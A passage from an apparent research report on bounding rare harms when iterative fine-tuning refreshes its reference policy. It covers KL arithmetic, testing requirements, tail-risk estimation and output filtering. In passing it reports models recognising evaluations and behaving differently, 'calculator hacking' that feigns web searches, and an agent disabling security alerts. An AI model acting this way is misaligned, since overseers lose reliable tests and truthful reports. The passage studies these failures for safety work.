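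It is unclear whether the new reference caused those gains, because each reset also restarted the optimizer, and Liu and colleagues report no test that separates the two effects. Later runs also changed the training data, the rewards, the number of samples per prompt and the length of text the model could handle.

A KL spike is a warning that the policy has quickly moved away from its reference, and resetting the reference in response removes that warning. The measured distance returns to zero, but the policy doesn't move back. If the snapshot was taken after the spike, the new reference also includes whatever caused it. In the third run, for example, the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop. The researchers noticed because the responses suddenly grew longer, and added a penalty for it. A fault that occurred once in a million answers could pass unnoticed into the next reference.

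### Errors that carry over

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) warn against always using the previous round's policy as the next reference. Some preference labels are wrong, and a model trained on them learns mistakes. When that model becomes the reference, the next round penalizes the policy for moving away from those mistakes, and new wrong labels add more.

They ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with helpfulness preferences, deliberately reversing 10% of the labels. Plain iterative DPO peaked in round two and got worse in round three. Wolf and colleagues' last-policy runs failed in a similar way, although they used a different training method and added no noise to the labels. NVIDIA's resets may have caused less trouble because checking a mathematics answer with a program is more reliable than using a preference label, but none of these studies tested that explanation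 directly.

Fu and Xue replace the last policy as the reference with a weighted average of the parameters of every policy so far, including the starting model. The system learns how much weight to give each policy, and an extra term in the objective keeps it from relying on only one. They measured how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the final model's answers to the starting model's. Without the extra term, the average relied almost entirely on one policy, and the final model won 63.0% of comparisons. A moderate setting of the term raised this to 68.4%, and a strong setting, which weighted all the policies nearly equally, gave 64.8%. On prompts from a different dataset, the same three settings gave 57.1%, 58.7% and 57.3%.

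The merged reference may improve quality, but it gives no bound on harm. Fu and Xue average the networks' weights, and the resulting network can give an output a higher probability than any of the original networks does. So even a large share for π0 in the average doesn't cap the probability ratio. Yang and colleagues' mixture combines probabilities instead, so one can calculate how far any output's probability can rise.

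### What 50 nats does to the bound

The distances in these experiments settle the question of whether a quantilizer-style bound could apply. The largest log-ratio can't be smaller than the average one, which is the KL divergence. So

worst-case factor ≥ e^KL.

In Wolf and colleagues' study, pooling the preference data helped most at a KL divergence of about 50 to 200 nats from π0. The worst-case factor is at least 5 × 10^21 at 50 nats and at least 7 × 10^86 at 200 nats. These KL values are averages over prompts, so at least one pair of prompt and answer has a probability ratio this large (own arithmetic).

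In the running example, the bound is uninformative for any policy more than 13.8 nats from π0. It would be informative at 50 nats only if π0 did the harm less than once in 5 × 10^21 outputs, a rate no test could confirm. An exact quantilizer with a divergence of 50 nats would keep about one part in 5 × 10^21 of π0's probability, which is roughly as much selection as 22 rounds at q = 0.1 (own arithmetic).

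The largest ratio between the final policy and π0 depends only on those two policies, not on the references the developer used along the way. The 50-to-200-nat range comes from runs that restarted from π0 in every round and measured their KL penalty from it. Restarting prevented the compounding and gave better answers, but even a single round with such a weak penalty made the bound empty.

The distances look much smaller per token. Wolf and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, so for a full-length answer, 50 nats is about 0.2 nats per token and 200 nats is about 0.8. At that length, a worst-case factor of at most 10 requires a KL of no more than 0.009 nats per token (own arithmetic). J-BOND's KL grows linearly, so the smallest possible worst-case factor grows exponentially, doubling with every additional 0.69 nats.

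A large worst-case factor doesn't mean that harm has grown, because KL doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. If the 100-word text from the saturation example is harmless, a policy that always produced it would be 69 nats from π0 and do no harm (own arithmetic). Much of the KL in real training may come from changes like this, such as a narrower style or less varied wording. But a policy 50 nats away could also do the one-in-a-million harm every time, since a complete switch to it takes only 13.8 nats.

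### What the experiments measured

None of these six studies set out to measure how often a rare severe harm occurred before and after a change of base. Wolf and colleagues measured gold scores, KL and the mismatch between reward distributions. They evaluated on 2,000 prompts, and one answer to each would give about a 0.2% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm (own arithmetic). The gold model predicts human preferences and might not give a harmful answer a lower score. Yang and colleagues and the NVIDIA team used tests of ability, and Fu and Xue used reward scores and win rates.

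Two of the studies come closer to measuring harm. The BOND researchers report that Gemma 1.1 7B beat a comparable model from Mistral on safety as well as on following instructions. That comparison is with another company's model rather than with π0, and a model can be safer on average while a rare fault becomes more common. Li and colleagues measured hallucinations, which are a real harm in areas such as medical imaging. But hallucinations are common and the training data targeted them directly, whereas the running example concerns a harm that nobody targeted.

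No experiment has measured the realized factor for a rare harm over several rounds, with either a moving or a fixed base. Researchers could measure it with a harmless stand-in, such as an odd phrase that π0 produces once in 1,000 answers. They could count the phrase after every round, with and without a refreshed base, in some runs where it tends to raise the reward and in others where it doesn't. Ten thousand answers per round would contain about ten cases at the starting rate, which is enough to detect a tenfold rise (own arithmetic). Small models would need only modest computing time, since Wolf and colleagues ran all four rounds for one seed in about 35 hours on a single graphics processor.

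## Can testing each new policy renew the guarantee?

Testing can renew the bound, but only for harms the tests detect, on the kinds of prompts they sample. A developer who measures a policy's harm rate before using it as a base can divide that rate by q, instead of the accumulated bound, to get the next policy's bound. In the running example, six exact rounds at q = 0.1 without tests leave no bound. If tests show that π5 does the harm at most once in a million outputs, π6 does it at most once in 100,000 (own arithmetic).

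The developer tests the trained model itself, so the measurement includes learning errors from earlier rounds. But testing doesn't undo any harm. If the scores ranked the harmful output highest in every round, π5 does the harm in one output in ten, and the developer will measure that rate. The bound improves only to the extent that earlier rounds multiplied the probability of harm by less than the maximum factor.

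### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a policy does the harm at rate r, and the developer draws n independent outputs from it. The chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − r)^n, or approximately e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. A policy with a harm rate above 3/n would therefore pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. After n clean tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

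With one answer to each of their 2,000 held-out prompts, Wolf and colleagues could have shown at best that a harm's rate was below 0.15%. One more round at q = 0.1 would turn that into 1.5%. The running example needs far more tests (own arithmetic):

| What the developer wants to show | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| The tested policy does the harm at most once in a million outputs | 3 million |
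| The next policy, after a round at q = 0.5, does too | 6 million |
| The next policy, after a round at q = 0.1, does too | 30 million |
| The policy after two untested rounds at q = 0.1 does too | 300 million |
| All six policies in a series of rounds at q = 0.1 do too, with a 5% chance of any error | 48 million for each base |

At q = 0.1, only outputs in the base's top tenth can appear in the next policy, and 30 million draws from the base include about 3 million of them. The last row needs more draws because each test can pass a bad policy by chance. Over six tests at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one such error can approach 30%. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the six tests raises the 3 in the formula to ln 120, or about 4.8.

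Passing is also harder than the table suggests. A policy that does the harm at a rate of exactly one in a million outputs fails a run of 3 million tests 95% of the time, so π0 would probably fail. A policy needs a rate of about one in 58 million or lower to pass 95% of the time. The developer can decide beforehand to allow a few failures, but then needs 4.7 million tests to allow one, or 7.8 million to allow three (own arithmetic).

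If the developer trains a model to imitate the selected outputs, the 30 million tests of the base are of little use, because a learning error of 0.001% can add harm at ten times the target rate. Testing the new model after training takes fewer tests, 3 million. But then the tests alone support the claim about this harm, and the cap on probability ratios adds nothing. The cap matters mainly for harms that the tests don't detect.

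Much worse harms matter even at much lower rates. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion tests with no harmful outcome (own arithmetic).

### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate such rates from fewer outputs. They sample from an unsafe model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference. They create this model by shifting the target model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the unsafe model, as in the rare-event version of the cross-entropy method. If the unsafe model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 draws, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe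 model as under the target, the estimated rate is 100/(500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000 (own arithmetic).

The method's estimates matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, a second model to classify answers as harmful or not, and a fixed set of prompts. The check used 10,000 direct samples per prompt, too few to confirm rates far below one in 10,000. If the same saving held at one in a million, it would cut 3 million tests to between 150,000 and 300,000 (own arithmetic), but the experiments don't show that it does.

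Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the target model itself. Their procedure generates many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies some answers from the groups that seem more likely to and drops some from the crowded groups. It adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability, which makes the final estimate correct on average even if the grouping is poor.

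The method was tested on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories and that followed one prompt with a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the estimates from the better versions averaged 1.25 to 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs. These versions were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the typical error of a single run was still larger than the rate being estimated.

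*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small set of test prompts to a larger one. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, fits a line to the ten riskiest prompts on a transformed scale, and extends the line to a larger number of prompts. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. A factor of ten is also the most that one round at q = 0.1 can increase expected harm. Across all settings, forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time.

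For even rarer outputs, with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) writes the small probability as a product of larger ones. Each is the chance of reaching the next score level after reaching the previous one. The rounds of selection in the earlier sections have the same structure.

These methods make a known harm much easier to track from one round to the next, but they don't replace the 3/n rule. If a steered model produces no harmful answers, the harm may be rare, or the developer may have steered in the wrong direction.

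### Harms and prompts that the tests leave out

Unlike the quantilizer's bound, a test covers only the harms its judge can recognize. The bound on every other harm is still divided by q each round. In the earlier example, π0 leaks private data in one output in a million and gives dangerous medical advice in one in 50,000. If the developer tests only for leaks, clean tests can return the bound on leaks to one in a million after every round. But at q = 0.1, the bound on dangerous medical advice reaches one in five after four rounds and no longer limits anything after the fifth (own arithmetic).

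Even the definition of a named harm may change. Liu and colleagues tuned several estimators to one threshold for toxic stories, then lowered the threshold so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because its samples came from a model steered towards the original, narrower harm. Estimates from the target model's own samples were off by no more than about 14%.

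Some harms are hard to foresee. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts.

Selection can also make the harm that a judge misses more common. Suppose π0 does the harm once in a million outputs and the judge catches 99% of cases. If the missed cases score highest and the caught cases score badly, two rounds at q = 0.1 remove every case the judge would catch and make the missed ones 100 times likelier. The harm rate is then one in a million again, but the judge detects none of it. A third round raises the rate to one in 100,000, and the tests still find no harm (own arithmetic).

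A test's result depends on which prompts it includes as well as which harms it measures. If a developer quantilizes the answers to each prompt separately, the cap of 10 holds for every prompt, including prompts nobody has tried. But a test measures only an average over the prompts in its sample. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target model, and the estimated harm rates changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%.

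The closest real case of re-testing each new policy comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with the previous model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves in any of 20 ways. Most of their forecasts for three GPT-5-series models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates after release.

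The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mostly attribute this error to differences between the replayed conversations and the real system. If the base policy's measured rate of harm were 21 times too low, the next policy's rate could reach 21 times its supposed bound.

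Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed. This suggests that realized factors between successive models are often close to 1 for misbehaviour frequent enough to be counted. But it is weak evidence about rare harms. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of 1 million. The chance that it appears is about 10% (own arithmetic).

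Replaying one reply also misses harms that develop slowly. In the earlier trading example, the catastrophe comes only after a million trades, and no single trade looks harmful. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper that makes a similar point, that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. OpenAI found incidents with a model built for long tasks only after employees had begun using it. It paused internal use and built new tests based on the failures, arguing that tests should match the length of real tasks.

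### Reusing the same tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the developer draws fresh tests and does not use the results to choose the policy. Suppose a developer trains 14 candidate policies, each of which causes the harm at a rate of one in a million outputs, and gives each 3 million fresh tests. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing, meaning that it shows no harm in its tests, but the chance that at least one passes is 51%. To bring that chance down to 5%, each candidate would need 5.6 million tests without harm (own arithmetic).

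Reusing the same prompts is worse. Suppose a policy does the harm on one prompt in 100,000, so it fails on about 30 of 3 million test prompts. The developer trains the model until it answers those 30 harmlessly. Retesting on the same 3 million prompts then finds no failures, which seems to show a rate below one in a million, but the rate on new prompts may still be one in 100,000 (own arithmetic).

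The training may also fix the underlying fault. OpenAI reports that improving its models' performance on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. Only fresh tests can show whether the improvement carries over in a given case. Outsiders usually can't tell how separate a company keeps its tests from its training. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* calls for third parties to confirm that Anthropic has no tight feedback loop between the two. In November 2026, the research organization Transluce announced a six-week pilot inside OpenAI to examine how well the company's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

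### Tests that the model recognizes

Fresh prompts don't help if the model recognises them as tests and behaves differently. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that reasoning about being tested became more common during reinforcement learning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

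Models can also learn to tell a test from real use without reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined Olmo, an open model family, at every stage of training. The ability was already present in the base model, grew while the model learned from example answers, and then stayed stable. But artificially strengthening or weakening the internal signal for this distinction changed the model's behaviour more at each later stage. A developer could therefore find that two successive policies recognise tests equally well, even though that recognition affects the second policy's behaviour more.

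Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests and 5.38% of real conversations as tests. In the worst case, a model never does the harm in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 98.9% of tests, only 33,000 of 3 million clean tests provide evidence about real use, and the bound weakens from one in a million to about one in 11,000 (own arithmetic).

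GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, so replaying real use largely avoids the problem for now. But OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and that later models may find a setting artificial that earlier ones found realistic.

Developers can't rely on models to say when they have noticed a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls stated recognition a lower bound on actual recognition, because a model may recognize a test without writing it down. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic safety report in which suppressing one internal signal of being tested led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior".

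Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed the test's purpose, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the tests to real sessions.

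The effect can also change abruptly between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests two successive Anthropic models on a task that tempts them to cheat, and describes the experiment as very tentative. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark lowered Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate from 57% to 53%, and Claude Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. A correction for test awareness measured on the first model would have been badly wrong for the second.

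### Whose guarantee it is

If π5 passes its tests, the developer can say that, on prompts like those tested, π6's rate of the tested harms is at most 1/q times the upper limit the tests set on π5's rate, plus any learning error. This bound depends only on π5's behaviour, not on π0, so it would hold even if π5 had come from an unknown source.

How much assurance the developer loses depends on why they trusted π0. If their only reason was that π0 passed a set of tests, then π5 passing the same tests on fresh prompts provides the same assurance about the same harms. But π0 may have earned trust in other ways, for example because it imitates careful people, or because people have used it for years without a disaster. Those reasons also cover harms that the tests don't measure, and they don't carry over to π5 just because it passes the tests. For such harms, the developer still has only the accumulated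 bound from π0.

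## Which ways of choosing the base keep a bound tied to the original model?

A bound stays tied to the original model, π0, if the latest policy's largest probability ratio to π0 never exceeds a limit the developer set in advance. A developer can guarantee this by keeping the base fixed, by limiting the total amount of selection, by mixing π0 back into each new base, or by filtering the final outputs against π0. Another approach is to let the ratio grow and try to remove the harm itself, but this needs much stronger assumptions.

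### Select from π0 every time

The simplest rule is to keep π0 as the base in every round and update only the score. Each round then produces a policy with

πt(y) ≤ π0(y)/q for every output y,

so the expected harm is at most π0's divided by q, however many rounds came before. The developer can still retrain the reward model on earlier rounds' outputs, because the bound holds for every score. Wolf and colleagues' most reliable runs worked this way, although their KL penalty was too weak to give a useful cap. A faulty score also does less damage, since its effect ends when the developer replaces it.

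Learning errors don't build up either. If a model imitates each round's selection with an error of at most ε, its harm rate is at most H0/q + ε in every round. With q = 0.1 and an error of 0.1%, this bound stays at about 0.1%. In the earlier recursion, where each round selected from the previous round's output, the same error raised the bound to 11% by round three (own arithmetic).

Harm still adds up across policies. Suppose each policy answers a million questions before it is replaced. In the running example, each policy causes at most ten severe harms on average, so five successive policies cause at most 50 on average. If each round had selected from the previous round's output, the bound for the same five policies would be 111,110. Even 50 may be far too many for a harm that must never happen. To keep the chance of even one case below 1% over ten million answers, a developer using q =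 0.1 needs a π0 that causes the harm at most once in 10 billion outputs (own arithmetic).

As with separate actions, a cap on each answer gives little protection against a harm that several answers produce together. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes this point about copyright. The trusted model there is one that never saw a particular work. Limiting how much more likely an answer can be than under that model protects against a single prompt chosen independently of the training data, but gives no guarantee across many prompts. If a user asks for a protected text in 20 pieces, and the trusted model would get each piece right 10% of the time, it would produce the whole text once in 10^20 attempts. A model allowed to give each answer up to 10 times as often as the trusted model could get every piece right every time (own arithmetic).

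The main drawback of a fixed base is that the cap limits rare good answers as much as harmful ones, which leads developers to refresh the base.

However, no other way of capping the ratio to π0 can achieve a higher average on the current score than a single quantilizer of π0 with the same cap. The optimality theorem from the first section covers every policy whose ratio to π0 stays below 1/q, including one produced over many rounds. The other methods can only make the policy easier to produce or protect it against learning errors.

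### Limit the total selection

A developer who wants to refresh the base can set a limit Q and stop before the product of the q's falls below Q. By the product rule, no output is then more than 1/Q times as likely as under π0. With Q = 0.01, the harm rate in the running example stays at or below one in 10,000. Splitting this limit equally over ten rounds gives q = 0.01^(1/10) ≈ 0.63 per round, so each round discards only the worst-scoring 37% of its base (own arithmetic).

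Quantilization can continue for any number of rounds within a fixed limit on total selection. Q = 0.01 allows 6.64 bits in total. If the first round uses half of them, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the total never reaches the limit. The values of q are then 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75 and so on, approaching 1, so later rounds change the policy very little.

The same limit applies to the other methods. Best-of-2 uses one bit per round, so 6.64 bits allow six rounds. For KL penalties, the values of R/β can add up to at most ln 100, about 4.6. Ten rounds with scores between 0 and 1 therefore need a β of at least 2.2 (own arithmetic).

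Ten rounds that each keep the top 63% of the previous policy take fewer samples than one round that keeps the top 1% of π0. The single round takes 100 draws for each training example, while the ten rounds take about 1.6 each, or about 16 in total. If the score never changes, both methods give the same final policy in theory.

Learning errors remove much of this advantage. An error in round one can grow by a factor of 1/0.63 in each of the nine later rounds. Over all ten rounds, the total can reach 169 times the error of a single round. With an error of 0.001% per round, the bound on the harm rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.18%. Two rounds at q = 0.1 have the same total selection but multiply the error by only 11, for a bound of about 0.02% (own arithmetic). A few strong rounds are therefore safer than many gentle ones if each round has a similar learning error.

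The developer also has to count every change to the model as a round. Fine-tuning it on new transcripts between two quantilization rounds to fix its tone, for example, adds a round without a cap, so the bound is lost.

### Mix π0 back into the base

The developer can also build each base from two sources, with a share λ of draws from π0 and the rest from the latest policy. Suppose the latest policy makes no output more than W times as likely as π0 does. The mixed base then makes no output more than λ + (1 − λ)W times as likely, and selection at q multiplies this by at most 1/q:

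new W ≤ (λ + (1 − λ)·W)/q.

If 1 − λ is smaller than q, this settles at

W = λ/(q − 1 + λ).

Suppose the developer takes three draws from π0 for every draw from the latest policy (λ = 0.75) and keeps the better half (q = 0.5). The worst-case factor is then 2 after the first round, 2.5 after the second and 2.75 after the third, and it approaches 3. If every round used π0 alone as the base, the factor would stay at 2.

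The condition has a simple explanation. Selection keeps a share q of the base. If the latest policy supplies more than that share, the selected outputs can all come from it, and the draws from π0 have no effect. If it supplies less, some of the selected outputs must be fresh draws from π0. In the example above, that is at least half of them. At q = 0.1, π0 has to supply more than 90% of the base (own arithmetic):

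| Share of π0 in the base, at q = 0.1 | Worst-case factor relative to π0 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 in every round |
| 95% | Rises towards 19 |
| 91% | Rises towards 91 |
| 90% | Grows by 9 in every round |
| 50% | Passes a million in round nine |
| 0% | Reaches a million in round six |

Yang and colleagues' mixture needed more than half its weight on π0 for the same reason, since best-of-2 can double a probability each round.

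If the score stays the same, the process with q = 0.5 and λ = 0.75 converges to the policy that keeps the top third of π0. This is the best policy with a cap of 3, so mixing loses nothing on the score, and it needs two draws per example instead of three. With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.95, the process converges to the top nineteenth of π0 and needs ten draws instead of 19. In both cases the accumulated learning error is at most 2ε after any number of rounds (own arithmetic). An output that one round discards can also return in the next, because π0 still produces it.

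Averaging the weights of two networks, as Fu and Xue did, doesn't keep the bound tied to the original model. Suppose two weights, u and v, control a harmful behaviour, and the log-odds of the harm are u·v − 13.8. One network has u = 10 and v = 0, and another has u = 0 and v = 10. Each causes the harm in about one in a million outputs. Their average has u = 5 and v = 5, which raises the log-odds to 11.2, so it causes the harm in more than 99.99% of outputs (own arithmetic). Real networks are far more complicated, but they also multiply weights together.

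For KL penalties, the natural mixture multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The reference is proportional to

π0(y)^α · πt−1(y)^(1−α).

Penalizing a policy for moving away from this reference is the same as applying two KL penalties, one of strength αβ toward π0 and one of strength (1 − α)β toward the previous policy. Each round multiplies the old log-ratio by 1 − α and adds the new score divided by β. The scores from all rounds together therefore contribute at most 1/α rounds' worth, and the worst-case factor is at most exp(R/(αβ)) (own arithmetic).

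Unlike the additive mixture, this one limits the total factor for any α above zero, but the limit can be very large. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.434, each round allows a factor of 10, so the total is limited to 100 when α is 0.5 and to 10^10 when α is 0.1. The bound on the one-in-a-million harm is useful only if α is above one-sixth. The influence of a faulty score also fades, and with α = 0.5 an eighth of it is left three rounds later (own arithmetic).

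### Filter the outputs against π0

These rules all constrain training. A developer can instead leave training alone and check each output as the final policy produces it. The filter draws y from πT and accepts it with probability

min(1, K·π0(y)/πT(y)).

If it rejects y, it draws a replacement from π0 and returns that. Accepted outputs contribute at most K·π0(y) to the probability of y, and replacements contribute at most π0(y), so no output is more than K + 1 times as likely as under π0.

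This holds whatever happened during training. Even if πT produces the one-in-a-million harm every time, with K = 9 the filter accepts the harmful output nine times in a million and otherwise returns a draw from π0. The total harm rate is about one in 100,000, the same as the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer (own arithmetic). The filter uses the trained model's actual probabilities, so the bound needs no separate allowance for learning errors. The developer must keep π0 and compute both probabilities exactly.

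Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed a filter of this kind to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. Their "safe" model is trained without access to the work in question. Their filter redraws from the same policy until it accepts an output, so the worst-case factor is K divided by the acceptance rate, which can be much larger than K. For example, after three exact rounds at q = 0.1, every output of π3 is 1,000 times as likely as under π0. With K = 9, the filter accepts 0.9% of draws from π3. Redrawing until one passes gives the same distribution as π3, with its factor of 1,000 (own arithmetic). Returning a draw from π0 after a rejection avoids this.

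Replacement preserves the bound but can lose nearly all the benefit of selection. In the same example, 99.1% of the answers come from π0. The average rank is just over 50 on the earlier 0 to 100 scale, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer of π0 averages 95 with the same cap of 10 (own arithmetic). So a filter can't recover the benefit of selection after a long series of uncontrolled rounds. It works better for checking a model that imitates a single round of selection from π0, because most of that model's ratios should already be close to the cap.

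Long texts make the problem worse. At 50 nats from π0, a distance where Wolf and colleagues' restarted runs still improved, a typical output is about 5 × 10^21 times as likely as under π0. With K = 9, the filter would accept it once in 6 × 10^20 attempts. Even 0.05 nats per token adds up to 12.8 nats over 256 tokens, where the filter would accept a typical output only once in 40,000 attempts (own arithmetic). Short answers are much easier to filter. If π0 answers "yes" 30% of the time and πT does so 90% of the time, the ratio is only 3, and the filter accepts every "yes".

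Vyas and colleagues tested the filter on an image model whose training data included many copies of two images, which stood in for copyrighted works. They compared this model with two others that had each seen only one of those images. With K set to 2^500, the filter rejected only 3.5% of the outputs. None of 2,000 images that passed was a copy.

A cap of 2^500 would be useless against the one-in-a-million harm, which needs a factor below 2^20. It may still protect against copying because, by their estimate, a model that never saw an image would reproduce it exactly about once in 2^7680 attempts. A large cap can be enough for harms that require one very specific output. Dangerous advice can be worded in many ways and is much more common, so it needs a far smaller cap.

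They also combined two language models trained on separate halves of the data by taking the lower of the two probabilities for each token and rescaling. For the larger pair, this could raise a token's probability above either model's by at most 0.228 bits on average. If every token in a text rose by that much, the text's probability would be more than a million times higher after 88 tokens (own arithmetic).

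### Let data set the cap

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cap but chooses its size from data. The developer sets a maximum acceptable harm rate and supplies labelled outputs from earlier policies. The method starts with a very small cap, which keeps the capped policy nearly identical to the safe one, then raises it. At each value, it estimates the capped policy's harm rate by reweighting the labelled outputs and adds an allowance that treats the next output as harmful. It stops when the estimate exceeds the maximum.

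They prove that the resulting expected harm is at most

a + max(a, B − a)·e,

where a is the tolerance, B is the largest possible harm from one output, and e measures how much the chosen cap changes when one labelled output is replaced by another. This guarantee assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the practical version approximates them.

The method is better suited to common harms than to rare ones. Suppose the tolerance is one in 100,000 and the capped policy makes some outputs ten times as likely. The allowance for the next output alone requires about a million labelled outputs, none of them harmful, and e would also have to be below about one in 100,000 (own arithmetic). The plain ratio cap doesn't need these data if the developer already trusts π0's harm rate. The data help when the developer wants a looser cap and has evidence that the outputs favoured under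 that cap are harmless.

Their most relevant experiment repeated the cycle of training and sampling over several rounds. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing molecules, and some sequences broke the rules of the test problem. In each round, the researchers trained the model with DPO on feedback about its latest sequences and then capped it before sampling again. Without the cap, more than 80% of the sequences soon broke the rules. The cap kept the rate near the chosen tolerance. With tolerances above 60%, the capped models found slightly better sequences than the uncapped ones, probably because they wasted fewer attempts.

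This is good evidence that a ratio cap can control a failure that grows over successive rounds. But a failure that affects more than half the outputs is easy to label and count, so the experiment is weak evidence about a one-in-a-million harm.

Prinster and colleagues allow the cap to be set relative to either the initial safe policy or the previous round's capped policy. Only the initial policy keeps the ratio tied to π0. If the previous policy is the reference, the ratio caps again multiply across rounds, and the guarantee depends on relabelling outputs in every round. As with re-testing, it then covers only the harms that the labels record.

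### When no single model is certain to be safe

The filter needs one trusted model. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a procedure that uses several models, at least s of which are safe, without identifying which ones. The procedure picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability each model gives that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

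An output that is likely under only one model will almost always fail this test. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of any harm is at most R times its average probability under the safest s models. This bound holds for every harm at once, as the quantilizer's does.

With two models, π0 and πT, and s = 1, a single attempt returns each output with the lower of its two probabilities. The harm rate is therefore no higher than either model's (own arithmetic). A common mistake that training removed stays rare, and a rare harm that training amplified becomes rare again. The drawback is that the procedure often gives no answer.

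How often the method refuses to answer depends on how much the safe models overlap. Suppose two of three models are safe and share 20% of their probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the chance of no answer after R attempts is then at most 0.9^R. Getting this limit below 5% takes 29 attempts, which raises the bound on harm to 29 times the safe models' average (own arithmetic). For long texts from separately trained language models, the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for tightly constrained outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

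One experiment tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, and its refusals fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. However, the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Two policies that have gone through different rounds of training would overlap much less.

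A developer could apply the procedure to several policies trained separately from π0, but a flaw in their shared training data or reward model could make the same harm common in all of them. Kalai and colleagues see a similar problem with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, since some work on many models.

Changing what happens after a rejection can break the bound. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that sometimes returns a rejected output instead of refusing, in one version by flipping a coin. Suppose the two models are π0 and a policy that always does the harm, with s = 1 and a single attempt. Half the draws come from the harmful policy, the test rejects nearly all of them, and the coin flip lets half of those through. The harm rate is then about 25% (own arithmetic). Refusing to answer and returning a fresh draw from π0 are both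 safer for a bound relative to π0.

### Remove harm in every round

These caps all limit rare good outputs as well as harmful ones. Demski hoped instead that each stage would detect catastrophes better than the last, so that the developer could remove them as the base changed.

Suppose a detector catches a share d of the probability of harm in each round, and the developer discards what it catches. In the worst case, selection multiplies the harm by 1/q and the detector leaves 1 − d of it:

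Ht ≤ Ht−1 · (1 − d)/q.

If harm grows by the maximum factor, the detector has to catch at least 1 − q of it to keep harm from growing. That is 50% at q = 0.5, 90% at q = 0.1 and 99% at q = 0.01. Smaller growth lowers the requirement, so if harm grows by a factor of 5, catching 80% is enough (own arithmetic). These figures ignore the small rescaling after the harmful outputs are removed.

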